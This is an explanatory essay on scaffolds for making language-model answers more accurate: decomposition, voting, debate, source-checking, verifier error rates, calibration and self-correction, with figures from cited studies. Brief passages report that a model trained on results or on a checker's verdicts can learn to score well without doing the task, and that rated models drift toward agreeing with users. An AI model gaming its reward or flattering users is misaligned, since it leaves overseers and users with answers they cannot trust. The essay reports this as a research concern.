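# Scaffolding AI systems for truth-seeking: designs and their limits

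## What is a truth-seeking scaffold, and why build one?

A truth-seeking scaffold is a set of programs, prompts, tools and roles that people build around a language model to make its answers more likely to be true. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer almost any question in fluent prose that reads equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. Some scaffolds split a question into smaller ones or compare several answers. Others have models argue against each other, or check claims against documents, proofs and events. All of them use extra computation to try to reduce errors, but they do not always succeed.

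### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can produce different answers, and an early token, such as the first digit of a date, constrains the tokens after it. Always taking the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, removes most of the variation but doesn't make the answer more accurate.

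In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts similar material well. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding answers that people prefer.

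Neither stage optimizes directly for truth. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted to text in the usual way will make errors even if every sentence it learned from was true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

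Post-training removes some of these errors but also rewards qualities other than accuracy. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they also prefer answers that agree with them. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers can reward correctness directly in mathematics and programming, where software checks the result, but no such software exists for most other questions.

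### What counts as a scaffold

*SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold, also called the harness, as the fixed part of a system that lies outside the model's weights: the standing instructions, the code that runs tools, and the code that extracts a final answer. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 programming agents, which are models that work through a task in steps. Their scaffolds ranged from a fixed sequence of stages to a branching search over possible solutions, and had between zero and 37 tools.

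Unlike training, which changes a model's weights and so affects every later answer, a scaffold changes only what the model reads, how often it runs and what happens to its output. The effect can still be large. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds around the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that involve running research code. With one scaffold, the model took 41% of its answers from the text that the unmodified code printed and 3% from looking at a figure. With the other, it took 21% and 31%. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and if a comparison changes both at once, readers can't tell which caused the difference. A scaffold can also affect training if developers use its verdicts as the reward, since the model may then learn whatever weaknesses the checker has.

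Truth-seeking requires more than honesty. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, that has to say whether Copernicus is right. It could honestly report its belief that the sun goes round the earth, but to seek the truth it would have to weigh that inherited belief against the astronomical observations. The essay lists seven ways of falling short, including confirmation bias, parroting common wisdom and giving answers too vague to disprove. Apart from the design of the standing instructions, no single remedy in its experiments worked reliably across the list, so a scaffold that fixes one fault may not fix another.

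### One question, five designs

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) studied how to find out whether a clinical trial used a placebo, an inert treatment made to look like the real one, because this helps readers of medical research judge how far to trust a result. They started with the method then used in Elicit, a research assistant, which ranked the paragraphs of the trial's published report by relevance and gave the top one to a model. The method failed on 14 of 48 trials. All 14 trials used a placebo, and the ranking had missed the clearest passage about it.

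Decomposition replaces the single question with several. Reppert and colleagues had the model list and describe the groups in the trial, and assess whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could have told which group they were in. Separately, the model checked each paragraph for evidence of a placebo, and the program combined the results.

In self-correction, the model answers "no placebo", is asked to look for mistakes in its answer, and revises it. This could catch a misreading, but it could hardly have helped with most of the 14 failures, because the model would reread the same selected text, and in ten cases that text contained no evidence of a placebo.

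A majority vote runs the model several times, or runs several models, and keeps the most common answer. If the runs make mistakes at random, the correct answers will outvote the wrong ones. But if all the runs read the same unhelpful paragraph, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

In a judged debate, one model argues that the trial used a placebo and another argues that it did not, each quoting the report. The first might cite a saline injection given to the control group, and the second might reply that the real drug had an obvious taste. A judge, who may not have read the whole report, decides between them.

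Source-checking starts from the finished claim, "this trial used a placebo", and searches the report for a passage that supports it. The check also has to confirm that the passage is about this trial, because medical papers often describe other people's trials too. Elicit's prompt already included a warning about this.

### The two assumptions behind most designs

Most of these designs rely on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call such cases computational and distinguish them from aesthetic cases, where a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and factual ones, where a model may recognise a name that it cannot recall. To test the factual kind, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such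 as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and kept the ability to confirm it longer when they were later trained on other material. But after training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked and still accepted the old one as correct too. A model used to check its own facts could therefore accept outdated ones.

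*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Their judgments were accurate more often than the steps were correct. The models therefore did better than a checker that accepted every step, which would have been accurate only as often as the steps were correct.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while checking may not. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Checking also takes computation. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), a small model with a trained verifier needed eight times the computation to match a majority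 vote on mathematics problems.

Voting depends on a different idea, that independent errors cancel. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and errs independently on each run. A majority of five runs will then be right about 84% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%. And if every run makes the same mistakes, a model that is right 70% of the time stays at 70%, no matter how many runs are added.

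Different models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Identifying the best model requires questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both ideas are therefore assumptions to test for each scaffold and each kind of question.

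### How to tell whether a scaffold works

Any such test needs ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the system being tested. For the placebo question, people read and labelled the trial reports, and they agreed strongly with one another. Measured against those labels, the decomposition raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. Reppert and colleagues then wrote a few lines of code that looked for words such as "open-label" and "placebo". This scored 94%, which showed that most of the gain on the yes-or-no question was possible with a simple keyword search. On the harder task of describing the placebo, the code scored only 10%, against 65% for the decomposition.

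Many scaffolds contain a checker, which can be a person, a model or a piece of software, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes a wrong answer. A false rejection turns down a right one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between a system's true accuracy and the score that such a checker reports:

reported score = (true accuracy × share of right answers accepted) + (true error rate × share of wrong answers accepted)

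*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a model judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, a system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the weak system's score, lower the strong one's, and shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 42. Anyone who has measured the judge's two error rates against ground truth can calculate a system's true accuracy from its reported score.

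False acceptances do more damage when the scaffold keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. With the same judge and the weaker system, every 100 attempts produce 18 accepted right answers and 24 accepted wrong ones. If the questions are all equally hard, about 43% of the final answers will be correct, however long the system keeps trying. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect checker limits accuracy in this way whatever the computing budget. A false rejection does less damage here because it only leads to another attempt.

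A scaffold may also need a measure of the model's confidence, for instance to determine when to stop or call in a person. That requires calibration, meaning that the model's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

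Scoring rules can reward a model for admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a loss of nine points for a mistake. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%. Evaluators still have to report the number of refusals. The same paper notes that a system that answers only a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up but is of little use.

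The last requirement is a matched-compute comparison, in which the scaffold and a simpler method are allowed the same amount of computation. Five models that discuss a question over two rounds make ten calls, and in the second round each also reads what the other four wrote. Under the accounting in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), such a discussion uses as many tokens as 10 to 30 separate samples from one model, depending on the length of the answers relative to the question. Comparing the discussion with one greedy answer therefore shows only that more computation helps.

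In figures that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked, a single run averaged 67.0% and discussion among five models reached 71.5%. A plain vote over the five opening answers, taken before any discussion, reached 74.7%. The discussion used more resources than the vote but scored about three points lower. Across nine published studies, a multi-model system beat a greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a baseline that used repeated samples. *PACE* therefore credits a scaffold with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of the resources compared.

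*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a reason to expect such results. The messages models send one another are derived from material that a single model could read directly, so they can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. With equal budgets for written reasoning, one model matched or beat every multi-model design tested, except at budgets too small for useful reasoning. The argument assumes that the single model makes full use of what it reads, so it is weaker when the text is long or cluttered. The placebo question seems to be such a case. There, putting the paper into a single prompt scored 69%, far below reading it paragraph by paragraph, though the paragraph method also used many more model calls and the model dates from 2022.

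### Where the programme came from

Reppert and colleagues worked at Ought, a non-profit research organisation that had set out its reasons a year earlier. Ought (2022) distinguished between supervising an AI system by rewarding whatever produces good final results and supervising it by judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds. Some results, such as the effects of a vaccine decades from now, will arrive too late to learn from. Where results do arrive in time, a capable system trained on them will eventually find ways to score well without doing the task well.

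The plan depended on breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, as Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes. Ought acknowledged that the plan might fail, because in both image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had overtaken the carefully structured systems that came first.

A broader programme called "AI for epistemics" developed later. Epistemics here means the ways people and institutions form their beliefs. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) divides the work into technical and social parts. The technical part tries to make AI systems better at finding things out relative to their other abilities. The social part concerns whether people trust what AI systems discover too little or too much. The technical projects the paper favours include generating forecasting questions in bulk and running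 experiments on which arguments and decompositions help people reach the truth in areas where answers are hard to verify.

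## Does breaking a question into parts make the answer more accurate?

Ought assumed that many workers, each doing small tasks without ever seeing the whole problem, could together do reasoning that none of them could do alone. Experiments since 2018 support this for problems that people already know how to split. There is much less evidence for other problems.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is Ought's name for a recursive way of answering questions. A person receives a question in a workspace and has perhaps 15 minutes to write notes, answer it or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who starts in a fresh workspace and can ask further sub-questions, so the work grows into a tree. A budget limits the size of the tree, and each person divides their share of the budget among their sub-questions. They use the answers they get back to write their own answer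 and pass it up the tree, until the original question is answered.

Each worker sees only their own question and the answers to their own sub-questions, so everything that passes between workers is on record and no hidden understanding can build up over time. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect and produces examples from which a model could learn to do the same work. A question such as "Why did the protagonist crash the car?" can't include the full text of the novel it is about, so workers pass pointers, which are references to longer texts or lists that the recipient opens only as far as necessary.

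Multiplication is an easy case for the scheme. One worker breaks two large numbers into smaller ones, asks others for the smaller products and adds up the results. In principle the tree of workers can run any algorithm, so the hard question is whether people working in short spells can come up with the right steps. Ought expected the most trouble with problems that people solve only after a long period of learning, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts and habits that a newcomer with 15 minutes lacks. One possible remedy was for a worker to ask first which approach to take, and then for the result of applying it.

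Between September and November 2018 the organisation tried a simpler version with people. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked on them for 48 hours in total and solved four. Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had left. The longest chain ran to 41 players and still failed, probably in part because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in their ten minutes. Turns went better when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

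The relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but this is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had no practice, 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, and the work passed from one player to the next instead of branching into a tree. The relay does show that handovers take time, and can use up all of a short turn.

### Splits designed by hand

In iterated decomposition, Reppert and colleagues replaced the human workers with a language model and had a human developer decide how to split the question. The developer starts with a simple split and tests it on questions with known answers. They then check a record of every call to the model to find the step that failed, and fix it by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewriting its prompt. They repeat this until the results are good enough or the money runs out.

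Reppert and colleagues tried the method on five tasks besides the yes-or-no placebo question. Four involved extracting details from clinical trials, and the fifth involved answering questions about research papers on language processing.

| Task | Starting method | Final method | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% | 50 |
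| List the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

Splitting the questions explains only part of these large gains. On the yes-or-no placebo question, nearly all the improvement came from checking every paragraph, and hardly any from reasoning about the groups in the trial. On the treatment question, 80% of the starting method's errors were claims that the paper didn't mention something it did mention, and in all of those cases the program had given the model the wrong paragraph. The final method for the last four tasks in the table chose paragraphs better and showed the model examples of good answers. On the language-processing papers, adding the examples raised the score from 55% to 69%. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly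 by making better use of long documents. Models can now read far more text at once, so the same splits might not bring the same gains today.

Splitting a question can also help for a reason unrelated to document length. Earlier research that Reppert and colleagues review found that a model got about 40% of compound questions wrong even when it could answer every component correctly, because it failed to combine the facts. Having the model ask and answer the follow-up questions explicitly reduced that share.

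### How errors compound

Splitting a task also creates more places to go wrong. If an answer depends on n steps, each with probability p of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, then every step is right with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

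The formula applies only where any single error makes the final answer wrong, as in a long calculation. A search through all the paragraphs of a paper can miss one mention of a placebo and still find another. The formula also doesn't imply that a single long answer is more accurate than a split one, because a model that writes out 1,000 steps in one go can make a mistake at any of them too. Splitting helps because a program can check or repeat each step before the next one relies on it.

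### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea, a system called MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

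MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the model. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next agent. Its prompt leaves out the thousands of earlier moves, so a long history can't degrade its answer.

Several agents attempt each move, and the program counts identical answers as votes for the same candidate. It keeps sampling until one candidate is k votes ahead of every other. If k is three, it could stop at three votes to none or at five to two.

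The program also discards answers before counting them if they are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, even if it could extract the intended answer. In the run itself, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A model that had misread the position tended to produce long reasoning that went back and forth.

The formula for the vote is short. Suppose that an agent gives the right move with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong move, and that votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the right move wins, with w votes against it and w + k votes for it. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong move wins by the same margin, and the probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror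 image, whatever the value of w. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right move wins. One of the two must eventually win, which gives:

chance that the right move wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Assuming a single wrong rival is pessimistic, because wrong votes that scatter over several moves are easier to beat.

The chance of an error-free run is this figure raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 times. Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives slightly more than one expected error and only about a 34% chance of none. With k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million times, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by roughly 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number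 of moves.

The steps also have to be this small for voting to work. At 99% accuracy per move, an agent that made 1,000 moves at a time would need about 23,000 attempts to produce one correct sequence, and two votes would hardly ever match.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They estimated that, at its error rate, requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but move 10,241 took 18 rounds. Several agents had read one peg upside down and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Such correlated errors violate the assumption that agents err independently, and one bad step can make a million-step run fail.

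MAKER had a great deal of help from people, who decided that each step would be one move. The prompt contained the complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and, in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A few lines of ordinary code can follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and explain that they wanted to test only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one.

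The method also needs the right answer to be likely at every step, and no wrong answer to be more likely. When a wrong answer is more likely, voting makes the result less accurate, as a simple majority vote also would. For example, if a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer and picks the right one 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right result to about 23%. Someone asking a model an obscure factual question usually doesn't know whether the model is more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one.

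### Does every problem have a good split?

Critics of factored cognition doubt that people know how to break most hard problems into small, independent parts. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some can be divided this way. But a plan that relies on splitting has to split the sub-problems as well, and a single sub-problem that can't be split can keep the whole problem from being solved.

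The critics' best examples come from engineering. Ten people designing a device have to keep explaining things to one another, because the cheapest way to fix a problem with the laser may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer never needed that much precision. Someone has to understand both sides to notice this, and probably nobody would if the work were split among a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time. Similarly, a business owner who is also a lawyer would often write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because one person would know both the law and what the business needs.

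A larger tree could even make the final answer less accurate. Workers decide which answers to pass upwards, and even if they are all honest, they may choose a persuasive answer over a correct one.

Defenders reply that human organisations are a poor guide to AI systems because copies of one model have no careers or departments to protect. They add that designers can develop an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The critics answer that small firms whose staff all want the same result still struggle to coordinate, because it is hard to know what another person's part of the job requires. Before the relay experiment, one researcher who was hopeful about the approach predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for the harder puzzles. The researcher later said that half-hour turns would have given it a better chance.

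Ought was also willing to split questions in ways that would need an impossible number of workers. It planned to train a model to imitate the results of whole branches of the tree, so that nobody would have to run them in full. This would avoid the need for so many workers, but someone would still have to find a correct split.

The critics seem right that the early successes are weak evidence on whether breaking a question into parts makes the answer more accurate. In both MAKER and iterated decomposition, people decided how to split the problem. A better test is to have the model decide.

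### Models that find their own split

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples of how to split up other kinds of task and let it work out how to apply them to the task at hand. For instance, to decide whether Tyrnava and Tindaya are in the same country, the model can ask where each place is, receive "Finland" and "Spain", and answer no. One part can also wait for the result of another.

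One study compared splitting a problem into parts and merging the answers with having the model reason through the whole problem several times and pick its most consistent answer, using the same amount of compute. One task was to take a particular letter from every word in a list and join the letters. Splitting became more accurate once the list reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words. In another task, the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, and splitting became more accurate between five and seven words. It brought no benefit on shorter lists, since the model could already do most of the work in one go and splitting and merging only added chances for error. Wrong sub-answers often carried through to the final answer, even though the model was invited to correct them as it merged.

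Meyerson and colleagues ran a similar but smaller experiment on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, multiplication has a textbook method that was surely in the model's training data.

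Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to split tasks using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The model can hand a sub-task to a fresh copy of itself, and that copy can delegate too. Each copy gets a reward for completing its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus that depends on the share of its sub-tasks that succeeded. Using the share instead of the number removes the incentive to create sub-tasks just to collect the bonus.

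One of their tests used an invented crafting game in which many items need ingredients that the player has to make first. They trained a small model on recipes four to six layers deep and tested it on recipes of seven to nine layers. The trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved much harder tasks than any they had trained on. In another test, agents divided up long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. They trained on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens and were tested on transcripts of up to 220,000.

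This kind of reward shows whether a sub-task succeeded but not whether it was worth setting. A sub-task that the model has just made up also often has no ground truth. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Before delegating, the model writes a list of weighted success criteria, which it can't change once the work starts. Another run of the same model later scores the result against that list. To stop the model from writing criteria that are merely easy to meet, the researchers have it attempt the same sub-task several times, check the attempts independently, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures. They also reward each delegation according to how much of the work it covered, but only if the whole task succeeded.

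The resulting system beat earlier recursive agents by 5.4 points on average in the crafting game and by 13.1 points in a second simulated environment. Most of the gain came from training the model to write good criteria, and criteria from an untrained model helped little.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of what models can discover on their own. It argues that ordinary training teaches them almost nothing about how to split a task, and that reinforcement learning on a modest budget rarely finds a good strategy. Its remedy is to train on demonstrations. For tasks where order doesn't matter, such as counting, the demonstrations divide the text into ranges and add up the results. Where order matters, they pass a running record from one part to the next. The disagreement with Gandhi and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because their starting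 model could already solve a few crafting tasks by delegating, and they used the bonus to get delegation started on the transcripts.

This work answers part of the critics' case by showing that models can learn when to delegate and what to ask for. But all of these tasks divide naturally into parts. Recipes consist of smaller recipes, and a transcript can be split into chunks. A model that has learned to use such structure may still be unable to break down an open scientific question.

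### When the model doesn't know the answer

Even splitting a question perfectly can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that require several facts. The models had no access to documents. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The steps were to list the founding members, name their capitals, and pick the northernmost. The researchers checked every split by hand, so a bad split could not cause a wrong answer.

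Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, with the full list of sub-questions, and one sub-question at a time. Splitting the questions helped the weaker models, sometimes substantially. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 32% to 59% when given the full list. For the three strongest models, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, the effect ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 8. GPT-5.1 fell from 54% to 46% on the hardest set when given the sub-questions one at a time. In some cases a model gave the right answer directly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts meant to lead to it.

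Splitting a question can also help detect wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues had the system say "I don't know" whenever the direct answer and the decomposed answer disagreed. For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of questions, this caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, whereas asking the model "Are you sure?" caught 37%. The disagreement test also did better than "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 pairings of model and question set, on a score that combines the share of errors a method catches with the share of its refusals that are justified.

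The test uses between five and six times as many tokens as a direct answer, while asking "Are you sure?" uses about 1.3 times as many. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the result, because asking the direct question repeatedly and comparing the answers used 6.5 times as many tokens and missed far more errors.

When a model's two answers disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, if either is. In about two-thirds of the disagreements that the researchers examined in the strongest models, both answers were wrong, so no rule for choosing between them could have helped. The test also misses any mistake that the model repeats in both answers. GPT-5.1 made many such mistakes on one set of questions, where asking "Are you sure?" scored 0.66 and checking for disagreement scored 0.53. Refusing to answer when either test flagged a possible error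 scored 0.75.

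## Can a model correct its own mistakes by checking again?

The simplest way to have a model correct itself is to ask "Are you sure?" and let it review and revise its answer without outside information. Accuracy can rise or fall as a result, because the model may fix a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. In experiments from 2023, accuracy mostly fell. Newer models do better, most clearly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

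### Three ways to check again

The basic design uses one prompt each for the answer, the critique and the revision. The later prompts include what the model wrote before, which is a weakness because models tend to repeat false statements already in their context.

Chain-of-verification is meant to prevent this repetition. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, and the revised list left them out.

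On list questions like this one, only about 17% of the names given by Llama 65B, an open model, were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. The method worked better when the model answered the test questions without seeing its draft. Open questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", also worked better than yes-or-no questions, where ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. The best version raised the share of correct names to 36%, mostly by shortening the lists. The average list lost about three-quarters of its wrong names and a third of its right ones.

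In cross-examination, one instance of a model questions another about a claim it has made. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The instance being questioned now answers that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera the goddess, and the examiner rejects the original claim. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

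Cross-examination relies on false claims being more likely than true ones to conflict with other things the model says. Across several sets of factual questions, it caught over 70% of false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" caught between 18% and 36% of false claims. But, like comparing direct and decomposed answers, cross-examination misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

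### When does a second look help?

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if the repairs, (1 − a)c, outnumber the spoiled answers, ab. Rearranged, the condition is:

c/b > a/(1 − a)

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and that a review repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the review repairs 30 answers and spoils 45, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. The repair rate is six times the spoiling rate, but it would have to be more than nine times the spoiling rate to improve a model that starts at 90%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 60% would rise to 69%. The review raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 86%.

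*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. The method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers but made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would improve accuracy on questions the model gets right less than about 84% of the time and reduce accuracy on easier ones.

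One remedy is to review only the answers likely to be wrong. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the formula to this case. In the 90% example, review would raise accuracy if the system selected wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it selected right ones. If it reviewed 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it would repair 18 answers in 1,000 and spoil nine, raising accuracy to 90.9%. So a rough sense of when it might be wrong can be enough for review to improve accuracy, provided that the repair and spoiling rates are the same for the answers it selects.

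### The 2023 experiments

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, ending the review if the model's answer was already right. Under that rule b is zero, so accuracy can't fall. But anyone who can apply the rule already has the correct answers and doesn't need the model's. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on primary-school mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

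Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers and let the models decide whether to change their own. On a sample of 200 of the mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in those questions often sounded relevant, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them. The researchers also tried three wordings of the request on two other models, and none of the wordings raised accuracy.

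Other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the critique prompt contained a fuller explanation of the task than the first prompt, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### Why models miss their own errors

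A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to catch it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the mistake and explained the sum, but when the same statement appeared in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

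Tsui measured the difference as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when it must correct its own error instead of a user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead models to change right answers to wrong ones.

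The 64.5% figure also applies to errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so this method helps with some real mistakes but leaves most uncorrected.

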